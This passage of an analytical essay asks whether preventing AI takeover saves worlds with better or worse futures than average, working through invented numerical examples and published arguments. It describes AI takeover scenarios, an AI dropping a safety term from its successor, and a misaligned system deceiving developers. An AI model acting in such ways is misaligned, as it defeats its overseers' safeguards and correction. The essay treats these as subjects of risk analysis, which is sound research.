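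An AI with almost human values would care about minds and might create enormous numbers of them. If its designers wanted it to fill the galaxies with happy beings, but its idea of happiness was slightly off, the beings it created might be anxious or depressed for their whole lives. The AI would see no reason to stop, since the beings would be happy by its own measure. Even a small error could cause vast suffering, because the suffering would grow with the number of beings created.

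A reversed goal would be worse still. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (last updated in 2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that contains an exact mathematical description, V, of what people value. Its designers want it to maximise V, but a very similar design would maximise −V and deliberately bring about the worst universe it could. Yudkowsky calls such an outcome a *hyperexistential* catastrophe, meaning one worse than everybody dying quickly and paperclips filling the universe.

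An AI could also make such an outcome more likely even if its goal had not been reversed. If it were vulnerable to extortion, a rival could threaten to create whatever V ranks lowest, because that would be the most effective threat against it. Threatening to torture people would not influence an AI that cares only about paperclips.

Yudkowsky considers and rejects a safeguard against faults that reverse an AI's goal. Designers could add a second term to the goal that makes the appearance of a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper the worst possible outcome. If a fault then reversed the goal, the AI would cover the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But an intelligent AI would realise that nobody would ever produce the code except because its own goal mentions it. The easiest way to prevent the code from appearing would be to leave the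 term out of the next version of itself, which would remove the protection. Yudkowsky considers having the term refer instead to a harmless event that would happen occasionally anyway, but he prefers a different approach.

He prefers that an early advanced AI carry out limited tasks and contain no full description of human values. It would avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. People training it with examples could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". A reversed sign would still be a disaster, but it would not direct the AI toward fates worse than death in particular, because its goal would not distinguish them from other bad outcomes. He concludes that developers should not aim for an AI of this kind to infer human values in general.

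Current language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they already contain much information about what people dread. This goes against the spirit of Yudkowsky's advice, but the danger he describes arises when that information forms part of what the AI is trying to achieve. A model can know what torture is without having a goal that refers to it.

Yudkowsky does not estimate how likely a reversed goal is. He thinks hyperexistential catastrophes are narrower targets than ordinary ones, so he considers it feasible to stay far away from them. He also thinks they are so bad that even very small probabilities of them are worth reducing. An AI that creates miserable beings by mistake seems easier to imagine than one with a reversed goal, but it would produce much less suffering because it would not be trying to produce any.

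It is also unclear whether near misses cause more suffering on average than alien goals do. An AI that has mostly absorbed human values would probably avoid creating the worst agonies. If its only goal were to make paperclips, it would have no such reason for restraint, and it might run detailed simulations of suffering creatures if this helped it plan or predict its rivals. An AI with slightly wrong values might also create fewer feeling beings than people would have wanted. There is a mechanism by which slightly wrong values could be worse than completely wrong ones, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the mechanisms that work in the other direction.

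If near misses are worse than alien goals, alignment research could also do harm in worlds that it fails to save. An AI would be unlikely to end up with nearly human goals if there were no alignment research, and it would have exactly the right goals if the research were perfect. The risk of a near miss is greatest somewhere between these extremes, so modest progress could move some worlds from an alien failure to a near miss. The formula in the previous section leaves out this harm because it gives every catastrophe a value of zero.

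Suppose a programme moves one percentage point of probability from takeover to a good future worth 100 units, a gain of 1 unit. Suppose it also moves five points from alien failures worth nothing to near misses worth −10 on average, a loss of 0.5 units. The programme still has a net gain of 0.5 units, half of what the first effect alone would give, but it would do net harm if near misses were worth less than −20 on average. These figures are invented, and no one has good estimates of the real ones.

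In 2018, a commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* predicted that thinking carefully about which worlds get saved would lead people to put more emphasis on AI and less on nuclear weapons, and, within AI safety, less on approaches that risk creating "almost aligned" AI. These changes would be similar to, but much less extreme than, those recommended by negative utilitarians, who hold that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness. The commenter called this a quick guess and gave no argument for it. They also doubted that more than a few days' study would be worthwhile, because it would soon require estimating what the future looks like after people have narrowly avoided an AI catastrophe.

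Near misses are only one possible source of *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, and that superintelligent AI could help prevent them as well as cause them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the most likely foreseeable cause is powerful technology in the hands of agents who are willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals, whether or not the suffering is intentional. These agents could be human, and their goals need not resemble human values. If he is right, ruthless competition, as in the racing world, may be a more important source of terrible futures than small errors in alignment.

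### When saving a world does harm

In a footnote to Forethought's report, MacAskill and Trammell similarly suggest that where existential risk is high, the risk of threats and of astronomical suffering is plausibly higher too. Depending on one's moral views, the average saved world could then be worse than nothing even if the average future is good, as in Trammell's example of preventing nuclear war.

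A racing world can have this result even if it doesn't usually turn out badly. Suppose AI developers have an 80% chance of cooperating and a 20% chance of racing. If people survive a race, their future is usually mediocre, but one time in ten rival powers use AI to make terrible threats against each other and carry them out on an enormous scale. Suppose also that the future after an AI takeover is worth zero. All these figures are invented.

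| | Cooperating | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of takeover | 5% | 60% |
| Value if the world survives | +50 | +10 nine times in ten, −300 one time in ten |
| Average value if it survives | +50 | −21 |

The average surviving world is worth about +43. If an effort removes the same share of the risk in both states, three quarters of the worlds it saves are racing ones, and the average saved world is worth about −3. Removing all takeover risk would lower the expected value of the future from 36.3 to 35.8.

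More than nine in ten of the saved worlds in this example are worth having, but the few terrible ones make the average negative. One can therefore defend the claim that saving worlds does harm without believing that a typical saved world is terrible. Defending it does require being fairly confident about rare and extreme outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate.

The −300 assigned to the terrible future depends on moral views. In the example, saving worlds is harmful only if the terrible future is at least about five times as bad as the cooperative future is good. Someone who thinks that intense suffering matters far more than intense happiness may find this ratio easy to accept. Someone who thinks that the worst likely future is about as bad as the cooperative one is good would replace −300 with −50. Preventing the catastrophe would then clearly do good, but the average saved world would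 be worth +15.5, about a third as much as the average surviving world.

The value of such futures probably depends on how digital beings fare. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* suggested that survival might be bad because wild animals suffer. MacAskill replied that he expects wild animals to be a tiny fraction of the future population. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital beings could live in many places where animals cannot. A world that neglects digital beings because it is busy competing could therefore do harm on an unprecedented scale.

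A commenter on Trammell's post objected that the future should be good whichever world gets saved. The commenter reasoned that beings seek out what makes them happy more often than what makes them suffer, that there is little reason to think pain is easier to create than pleasure, and that people will probably create more enjoyment and reward than punishment. These are reasonable grounds for thinking most futures are positive, but they apply less well to threats, because someone who carries out a threat makes others suffer on purpose. Trammell allowed that a full analysis might justify the usual focus on reducing existential risk, but thought people should do the analysis before relying on its conclusion.

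In their footnote, MacAskill and Trammell write only that it could become plausible that the average saved world is negative, and elsewhere in the report they assume that the future given survival has positive value. The example above shows that the average is negative only given either a rather high chance of terrible futures or a moral view that gives them great weight.

### Whether survivors could put things right

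People who are unsure whether the future will be good often argue that humanity should survive for now and decide later, because extinction is permanent, while survivors can always change course or, in the worst case, choose to die out. This argument appeals to *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that humanity should preserve its ability to recognise value and steer the future, because we may be profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims. MacAskill made a similar point in 2014, though he thought that considerably reducing the population was a more realistic option than extinction.

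If survivors could reliably end a terrible future, no saved world would be worth much less than zero. In the racing example, ending every terrible future early would change the value of each from −300 to about zero and raise the average value of a saved world from −3 to about +19. Ending about one in seven would be enough to bring the average up to zero. But even at +19, the average saved world would be worth less than half as much as the average surviving world. To remove the discount entirely, survivors would have to turn poor futures into good ones, which is much harder than ending them.

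*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an October 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people living in a dystopia are very unlikely to be able to reflect carefully and coordinate to end it, or to want to. If they were able and willing, their world would probably not be so dystopian. The post does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction, but it supports putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives.

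A fuller version of this reasoning appears in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of S. T. Rozendal's 2019 master's thesis in philosophy. An option is normally valuable when it is very uncertain whether one will need it, losing it is irreversible, and one will be able to choose later with better information. Rozendal accepts that human survival roughly meets the first two conditions, though another intelligent species might evolve after human extinction, since the Earth should stay habitable for at least several hundred million years. He doubts that human survival meets the third condition.

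To test it, Rozendal asks whether a future society would be able and motivated to change course. The option has value only if the society is both. But a society that is powerful, well coordinated and concerned for the good of everyone is unlikely to be heading for a bad future. The futures people worry about come from societies that are powerful but unwise, or that cannot coordinate, and these societies would not use the option well.

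Rozendal admits some exceptions. A wise society might discover an unexpected reason to think that its future will be bad. A small group of altruists might be able to end a terrible civilisation without making things worse. But this kind of option value has a drawback, because a small group could then also end a wonderful civilisation.

The 2023 post also collects similar arguments from other writers. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz think that reducing extinction risk is good overall but that its option value is small. They expect most of the badness of the future to come from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people today. Gloor argues that people are most afraid of accidents, in which events pass a point of no return before careful and kind people get the chance to decide. A future that such people chose after long deliberation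 is nobody's greatest fear, in his view.

These writers argue for the link between how bad a future is and how hard it is to correct, but they mostly assert, rather than argue, that the worst futures would come from bad or indifferent rulers. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* doubted that even careful reflection would be safe, since people might conclude that they should punish outsiders severely, or accept a huge risk of suffering for a huge amount of happiness. This would weaken option value further, because some futures would be bad even if their rulers could change them and had thought hard about whether to.

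The reply from option value is weakest for near misses. If an AI with distorted values has firm control of the future, the survivors cannot correct it, and the AI has no reason to correct itself. In a racing world where humans keep control of their AI systems, someone could at least change course. But several rivals might have to agree, and DiGiovanni points out that if civilisations spread into space before reflecting together on their values, the distances between them could make coordination very difficult.

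The objections also concern terrible futures, while most of the saved worlds in the racing example are only mediocre. People in a badly run country may improve it if power remains divided and they can still argue with each other. Gloor himself grants that option value makes reducing extinction risk considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even after long reflection there may be some suffering left to prevent, and later generations will know more and may find considerations that change the question. How much the survivors of a mediocre world could improve it would depend on how long they had before their values and institutions became permanent.

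## The case that saved worlds are average or better

A high risk of catastrophe and a poor future for survivors are correlated only if something causes both. Some critics of the discount think the causes of AI risk have little effect on how well survivors do later, so saved worlds are about average. Others think some of these causes also make good futures better, so preventing AI takeover might save unusually valuable worlds.

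### Facts that hold in every world

One commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* expected the future to be good whichever world gets saved, based on very general facts such as what beings tend to seek and how fully physics allows them to satisfy their preferences. These facts are the same in a world that nearly suffered an AI takeover as in one that was never in danger. If they determined the value of the future, V would be equal in every state, and saved worlds would be worth exactly as much as surviving ones.

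But these facts seem better at showing that the future is good than how good it is. Even if people in well-run and badly run worlds all prefer happiness to misery, one world might still achieve 19 times as much as the other. For these facts to make the futures equally good, they would have to lead almost every civilisation to about the same outcome, and MacAskill and Assadi doubt that kind of convergence. The commenter therefore has a reasonable answer to Trammell's extreme case, in which saving violent worlds does harm, but not to a smaller discount on worlds that are all worth having.

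Trammell wanted a full analysis first, but made an exception for people who were very confident or thought doom was very near. Someone replied that even if doom is near, a few people could work on the philosophy while most try to prevent the catastrophes that would interrupt it, and Trammell agreed.

### Whether people stay as they were

A near-catastrophe may also be weak evidence about later centuries because people change. The commenter who argued this most fully in the discussion of *Which World Gets Saved* considered someone about to start a nuclear war that would have wiped out humanity. That person may have been responding to an unusual situation or unlike most other people, and in either case we learn little about how humanity usually behaves. Even if most people would have done the same, they might not always be like that.

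The commenter thought this last possibility mattered most. Culture seems to affect even traits that look biologically fixed, such as how easily optical illusions fool people, and nobody designed those influences. Deliberate attempts to change behaviour often fail, but the sciences behind them are young. The commenter found it plausible that these sciences could produce very effective ways to reduce violence within decades. Giving the selection effect too much weight would be like letting a child keep a gun on the grounds that any accident would show the child was always going to be reckless.

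Another reader thought Trammell had misdescribed Pinker, who does not claim that people are peaceful by nature. As this reader understood Pinker, violent instincts have hardly changed, and violence has declined because of trade, new social norms and the growing power of women. On this reading, a world war would mostly be evidence about the stage a society had reached.

Trammell accepted that the malleability of behaviour was a good argument against relying on his nuclear example. But he maintained that other factors, such as how technology develops, could still make the value of a saved world depend on the risk. The commenter replied that most such factors ultimately depend on psychology, since physics limits what technology can do, but people decide whether to use it well and can change their institutions.

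The two-state example shows how much the permanence of government quality could matter. Well-run worlds are worth 19% of the best feasible future and have a 2% risk, while badly run worlds are worth 1% and have a 38% risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the quality of government at the time of the danger becomes permanent, and that otherwise both kinds of world end up worth 10%. If an effort removes the same share of the risk in both states, the average saved world is worth about 6% and the average surviving world about 11%. The ordinary calculation is then too high by a factor of 1.9, compared with 6.3 when bad government always lasts. With only a 10% chance of permanence, the factor falls to 1.1.

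People's ability to change removes most of the discount only if they will probably have time to change. That may be a safe assumption after a narrowly avoided nuclear war, but it is less safe for AI because lock-in could happen early.

### Risk from technical facts

The character of a society would matter less if the danger came mainly from the technology. If alignment is hard, a well-run society has to solve the same hard problem as a badly run one. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, Ben West wrote that much of his estimate of the risk depended on how hard alignment is and how likely a software intelligence explosion is, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. He thought both questions were largely unrelated to how likely humanity is to flourish.

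MacAskill replies that a world where one person's effort is decisive is probably badly run. This limits West's argument when the question is what one extra person achieves. But West's point could still weaken the link between total risk and bad government, and how much depends on how the technical and social causes of risk combine.

The technical risk and the risk that depends on government might add up. Suppose half of the 20% risk in the two-state example is technical and equal in both states, and the other half depends on government as before. The risk becomes 11% in the well-run state and 29% in the badly run one. The average saved world is then worth about 6% and the average surviving world about 11%, the same as when bad government had a 50% chance of becoming permanent. Halving the effect of government on the risk narrows the gap between saved and surviving worlds as much as halving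 its effect on the future.

But technical difficulty might instead multiply the risk that bad government creates. A careful society could take longer over a hard alignment problem, while a reckless one would release the system anyway. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that the risk in each kind of world is 50% higher if it is hard and 50% lower if it is easy. The risk is then 3% or 1% in a well-run world and 57% or 19% in a badly run one. Adding up the four cases gives an average saved world worth 1.9%, the same as before the example included alignment difficulty.

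Someone can therefore be very uncertain about alignment, and think it matters enormously to the risk, and still have no reason to reduce the discount. West's argument works only if much of the risk remains in well-run worlds. This is most plausible if a misaligned system could deceive even careful, unhurried developers. If caution and time would solve most of the problem, bad government remains a major cause of the danger no matter how hard the technical work is.

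### How much value computers could produce

Some technical facts could make saved worlds better than average. MacAskill and Trammell give an example in Forethought's report as an argument against their own position. The example is *optimal algorithmic efficiency*, which is how much capability the best possible software could get from a given number of FLOP (a computer's basic arithmetic operations). They think people should currently be unsure how high it is.

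If computation can be used very efficiently, AI systems could go from harmless to dangerous quickly, which would increase the risk of takeover. But each operation could also produce more value, so the best feasible future would be better. A person who prevents a takeover is therefore more likely to be in a high-efficiency world, where there is more value to save.

An invented example gives a sense of the size. Suppose high and low efficiency are equally likely. With high efficiency the risk is 30% and the best feasible future is worth 10 units, and with low efficiency the risk is 5% and the best feasible future is worth 1 unit. Call the value of the best feasible future the *ceiling*, and suppose survivors achieve the same share of it in both cases. If an effort removes the same share of the risk in each, six out of seven saved worlds have high efficiency:

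average ceiling of saved worlds = (0.30 × 10 + 0.05 × 1) / 0.35 = 8.7

average ceiling of surviving worlds = (0.70 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) / 1.65 = 4.8

The ordinary calculation would then be too low, and the effort would be worth 1.8 times as much as it appeared to be.

This also answers Trammell's commenter, who could think of few relevant facts that did not depend on human psychology. A physical limit on what computers can do would still apply after people changed their culture and biology, so its effect on the future would not fade as society improved, unlike the effects of bad government.

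MacAskill and Trammell still think their argument for a discount is stronger, mainly because they are unsure how closely efficiency is correlated with either risk or value, though they acknowledge that this is debatable. Both correlations could be weak. A high limit makes the next few decades more dangerous only if developers get near it soon. If that takes centuries, the limit could greatly affect the value of the future without much affecting the risk of takeover. And software that solves problems with fewer operations will not necessarily produce happiness with fewer operations.

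The argument also assumes that value grows in proportion to output. If the value of a future has a low upper limit, greater efficiency would add little value. Longtermists who expect value to grow in proportion to resources should take the argument more seriously, and they are often the people who regard the long-run future as overwhelmingly important.

Rapid progress could also leave people less time to make good decisions, so that they achieve a smaller share of a higher maximum possible value. In the example, the share would have to be ten times smaller with high efficiency for saved worlds to be no better than surviving ones. That is a large fall, but the well-run and badly run worlds in MacAskill and Trammell's own illustration differ by at least as much.

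### Competition as a cause of progress

A commenter who posts as Larks thought MacAskill and Trammell had missed a much bigger reason to doubt the discount, which was competition. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill briefly argues that worlds in need of rescue tend to be badly coordinated or badly led. Larks replied, in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that uncoordinated competition has often had much better results than coordination. Scientists compete to innovate, companies compete to give customers what they want at low cost, and countries compete with each other. This competition also makes AI more dangerous, so a world with one dominant power, which Larks called a leviathan, might be more likely to survive but have a worse future if it did.

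David Mathers objected that the historical claim was too vague to test. Even if competition has often done better than coordination, the reverse may have happened more often. He added that free markets also involve coordination, since people coordinate extensively inside firms, and markets partly depend on stable government and the rule of law.

Larks answered that the dispute was about competition between large groups, and that nobody denied the value of coordination within them. MacAskill claimed that worlds saved at the margin would not be very good. Larks argued that the features that endanger those worlds also cause good things elsewhere, so the saved worlds might be very good. Mathers conceded that this was fair.

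His objection still has some force, because a race to build AI may not have the benefits of ordinary competition. Carmakers have a reason to make their cars safer than their rivals' because selling a dangerous car may lose them customers and lead to lawsuits. But an AI takeover would harm everyone, and might leave no customers or courts to punish the firm that caused it. If competition has been good mainly where laws made firms pay for the harm they caused, a world that barely survived an unregulated race may lack the laws that made competition useful.

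MacAskill broadly agreed with Larks about history but thought it very unclear how far past success would carry over to the future. He questioned how well today's decentralised society is doing, given how it treats animals and handles existential risk. A centralised society might not have done better, but even a small chance of a large improvement for animals would matter a lot.

He also listed reasons liberal institutions have worked that might not apply after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all human work. At present, extra resources bring rapidly diminishing benefits to any one person or group, so it makes sense to spread them widely and let people trade. Liberal democracies have been good at science and economic growth, and societies that are good at those things have tended to be the best ones. MacAskill expects that being good at them will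 no longer distinguish societies. Liberal institutions also help people with different aims avoid conflict, but future beings could be designed to have compatible aims, and he suspects there are other ways to keep the peace.

His last argument was that people judge autocracy with intuitions about risk that may be wrong for the very long run. Autocracy seems frightening because the wrong person might be in charge. But if the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a real chance of a near-best future can be worth more than a guarantee of an acceptable one. The argument is stronger if the future has to go well in several ways at once. Suppose the future is worthless unless three things all go right, and each has a 50% chance. The chance of success is one in eight if different people decide them independently, but one in two if a single ruler gets either all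 of them right or all of them wrong.

On these assumptions, the ruler would be the better bet if the chance of success were above one in eight. But the example gives every failure a value of zero, and an autocrat who gets everything wrong could produce a future much worse than nothing. Another worry is that people who set out to concentrate power usually cannot choose who ends up with it. MacAskill was torn about centralisation and said he strongly shared the presumption in favour of liberalism and decentralisation. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two essays in the series with him, expressed a similar view in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He had some sympathy with the worry that aiming for the very best futures could lead people to centralise power and hope that its holders decide well. He thought concentrated power looks bad in practice, both for reaching great futures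 and for improving ordinary ones.

### What competition might do later

A stronger reply to Larks is that competition can destroy the things it once helped to produce. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced, and most people would probably not have chosen the change if given the choice.

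The same thing could happen to digital minds. If owners can copy and modify them easily, those that work best will multiply. They might come to enjoy their work more, or they might become more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they could stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. In space, groups that use all their resources to spread and reproduce could displace groups that don't. Assadi uses the term *value erosion*, coined by the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, for the possibility that competition permanently deprives the future of most of its potential.

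Larks's evidence comes from a period when these pressures may have been unusually weak. Assadi points out that people today are far richer than survival requires, so they can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so fast that the institutions best suited to one level of it have little time to spread before the next arrives. If growth stops, population may catch up with wealth, and if technology stops improving, the most competitive practices will have enough time to displace the rest. Past competition often improved people's lives, but this may have been because they could still do things that did not help them compete.

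Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He notes that the present world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution. He argues only that being good at surviving and being morally good are different properties, and that it would be strange to assume they correlate perfectly.

He also supports part of Larks's case by saying that a world government could prevent value erosion but might bring global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Its rulers would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, because they would have no other societies to compare theirs with.

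But Assadi describes two other ways to escape the pressure. The first is for several powers to coordinate without a common ruler, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s. They limited licences, divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day, and they enforced the system themselves. The second is for defence to become so much easier than attack that each group can safely ignore its rivals. A world that has just come through an AI race probably has neither a world government nor strong coordination, so it seems more exposed to value erosion than a typical surviving world.

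The possibility of coordination without a ruler weakens Larks's argument because competitive worlds must then be compared with something better than a leviathan. In an invented example, half of all worlds are racing to build AI, with a 30% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 10 if they survive, and the other half have a 5% risk. If the safer worlds are all leviathans with futures worth 4, the average saved world is worth 9.1 and the average surviving world 6.5. If they are all societies of cooperating powers with futures worth 20, the average saved world is worth 11.4 and the average surviving world 15.8. On these numbers, saved worlds are better on average than surviving ones only if fewer than three in eight of the safer worlds are cooperative. Larks gave a reason to think that a racing world would have a better future than a leviathan, but the argument also depends on leviathans being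 common among the safer worlds.

### When the effects pull in opposite directions

More than one of these links can operate at once. The governance example made saved worlds 6.3 times less valuable than surviving worlds, while the efficiency example made them 1.8 times more valuable. To combine them, suppose that government and efficiency are independent. The risk in each state is 20% multiplied by a factor for government (1.9 if badly run, 0.1 if well run) and a factor for efficiency (12/7 if high, 2/7 if low). The value of survival is F multiplied by the ceiling, so a well-run world with high efficiency is worth 19% of 10, or 1.9. This produces four equally likely states:

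| Government | Efficiency | Risk | Value if the world survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | High | 3.4% | 1.90 |
| Well run | Low | 0.6% | 0.19 |
| Badly run | High | 65.1% | 0.10 |
| Badly run | Low | 10.9% | 0.01 |

If an effort removes the same share of the risk in every state, the average saved world is worth 0.17 and the average surviving world 0.65, a ratio of about 0.26. The ordinary calculation is therefore too high by a factor of 3.9. Most saved worlds have high efficiency, but most are badly run and waste nearly all of the extra potential.

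The result reverses if risk depends less on how well a world is run. Suppose the average risk is 25% in badly run worlds and 15% in well-run ones, with everything else the same. The average saved world is then worth 0.68 and the average surviving world 0.52, so saved worlds are about 1.3 times as valuable. The two effects cancel when badly run worlds are about 2.4 times as dangerous as well-run ones, compared with 19 times in MacAskill and Trammell's illustration.

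The break-even point would move if efficiency had less effect on the ceiling or the risk. It would also move if government and efficiency were not independent, for example if very fast AI progress made good government harder.

If saved worlds are bad on average, higher efficiency makes saving them more harmful, because computers that could support more happiness could presumably also support more suffering. If badly run futures are worth −3% of their ceiling instead of 1%, with the original risks of 38% and 2%, the average saved world is worth −0.019 when every ceiling is 1 and −0.17 with the two levels of efficiency.

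## Where effort changes the outcome

Most of the calculations so far assume that an effort removes the same share of the risk in every state, so most of the worlds it saves come from the most dangerous states. But those states may also be the hardest to help. One more research programme probably won't stop an AI takeover that is almost certain, and it has hardly anything to prevent if a takeover is almost impossible. Extra work matters most when the outcome is in doubt, just as a thousand extra votes can decide a close election but not a landslide.

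Even if the most dangerous worlds have the worst futures, the worlds that effort saves may not be much worse than average. That depends on how good the future would be in worlds where effort could decide whether humanity survives.

### Safe, hopeless and undecided worlds

The *odds* of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, so an 80% chance gives odds of 4 to 1. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of survival, +6 means 99.75%, and −6 means 0.25%.

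Suppose an effort raises the log-odds of survival by the same small amount in every state. The chance of survival in a state, s, then rises by an amount proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 50% and falls towards zero as s approaches 0% or 100%. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty about AI catastrophe, assumed a curve of this shape and wrote that if the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, work on alignment probably achieves little either way. By the s(1 − s) rule, it achieves about a twenty-fifth of what it would if the risk were certain to be 50%.

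An invented example shows how this affects the value of saved worlds. It has three equally likely states, and safer states have better futures.

| State | Log-odds of survival | Chance of survival | F | Share of saved worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hopeless | −6 | 0.25% | 1% | 1% |
| In the balance | 0 | 50% | 10% | 98% |
| Nearly safe | +6 | 99.75% | 19% | 1% |

The average saved world is worth 10% of the best feasible future and the average surviving world is worth 16%, so the ordinary calculation is too high by a factor of 1.6. If the effort instead removed the same share of the risk in every state, the average saved world would be worth only 4%, and the ordinary calculation would be too high by a factor of four.

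The size of the discount also depends on how dangerous the world is overall. If a state has probability p and survival chance s, its share of surviving worlds is proportional to p·s. Its share of saved worlds is proportional to p·s(1 − s), which is the same weight multiplied by the risk. If survival is unlikely in every state, the risk is close to 100% everywhere, so saved worlds are nearly a fair sample of surviving ones. If survival is likely in every state, the result is almost the same as if effort removed an equal share of the risk in each state.

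If all three log-odds in the example are lowered by 6, the average saved world is worth 18.9% and the average surviving world 19.0%. If they are all raised by 6, the values are 1.1% and 11.8%. The discount should therefore be small for people who think a takeover is very likely however well the world is run, and large for people who think most worlds are safe. MacAskill and Trammell's illustration, with risks of 2% and 38%, is closer to the optimistic case. An equal shift in log-odds would reduce its discount only from 6.3-fold to about fivefold.

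These results apply to small efforts. A programme large enough to raise the log-odds by 6 in every state would give the nearly hopeless worlds a 50% chance of survival. Those worlds would make up half of the ones it saved, and the average saved world would be worth 5.5%. The first efforts against a risk may therefore save fairly good worlds, and later efforts worse ones.

The assumption that an effort shifts the log-odds equally everywhere may also be wrong. A new alignment method might help careful developers much more than careless ones, or it might help them less because they would have found it themselves.

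### When nobody knows how hard alignment is

*Core views on AI safety*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in March 2023, similarly divides the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

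Anthropic expected safety research to have the most impact in intermediate scenarios and wanted a research programme that would help most there. In pessimistic scenarios, it planned to gather evidence that safety techniques fail and to warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous systems. Other kinds of effort can therefore still help where alignment research cannot. Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

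Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a mathematical treatment of problems like this. His first post, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, assumes that a problem has a threshold D, and that people solve it completely once they have spent D units of resources on it and not before. Nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. As a rough approximation, he spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z units is then

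ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of total spending adds the same amount to the chance of averting catastrophe, so an extra unit of spending is worth half as much once the total has doubled.

The model also applies to worlds that do different amounts of research. In a hypothetical example, the difficulty of alignment lies between 1 and 10,000 units in both a well-run and a badly run world, but the well-run world does ten times as much work before advanced AI arrives.

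| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Research before the deadline | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Chance of solving alignment | 75% | 50% |
| Gain from one more unit | 0.011 points | 0.109 points |
| Gain from 1% more research | 0.11 points | 0.11 points |

If the two worlds are equally likely and have futures worth 19% and 1%, one extra unit of effort saves worlds worth 2.6% on average, compared with 11.8% for surviving worlds. This agrees with MacAskill's point that a person is more likely to be decisive where others have left the work undone. But an effort that makes the field 1% larger saves both kinds of world equally often, for an average worth of 10%. So a researcher who does one person's work may save quite different worlds from an organiser who attracts a fixed percentage of extra people. People can count how many researchers the field has now, so much of the uncertainty is about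 how many will join before the deadline.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt turned the model into a formula for the value of research. In its simplest form, a dollar spent on a problem yields

p·B / (R·ln(y/z))

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion he guessed at $5 billion of yearly spending, a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success within a hundred times the spending so far, which gives $22 for every dollar.

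Because of the logarithm, the estimate depends only weakly on difficulty. If someone thought fusion might take a million times the spending so far instead of a hundred times, their estimate would fall only threefold, provided p stayed the same. Cotton-Barratt concluded that a problem's difficulty usually matters less than its scale and how much work others have done on it. But he allowed that work is worth very little if the problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or certainly far beyond current means, like sending people to other stars.

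The range in which alignment research is useful could be wide. In the log-odds example, nearly all the gain comes from one state because the other two are so extreme, but people who are unsure of the difficulty by several orders of magnitude should expect useful work across most of that range. The model treats a problem as completely solved once spending reaches the threshold, so it leaves out near misses, which may be common when people barely solve the problem in time.

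*Dissolving AI Risk* starts from what people believe about the risk. A health economist who posts as Froolow entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making body that had invited challenges to its estimates of AI risk. The essay uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe happens only if several conditions all hold. For example, alignment must be hard, and people must fail to contain a misaligned system that seeks power. Froolow asked 42 readers of forums on AI risk for the probability of each condition. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an AI that its makers can't control.

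Froolow then simulated 5,000 possible worlds by picking one person's answer to each question at random and multiplying the answers together. In about half of these worlds the risk was below 3%, and in about one in twenty it was 50% or more. The results lean towards low risk because one low answer makes the product much smaller, and a high answer can't raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, while the ordinary mean was 9.65%.

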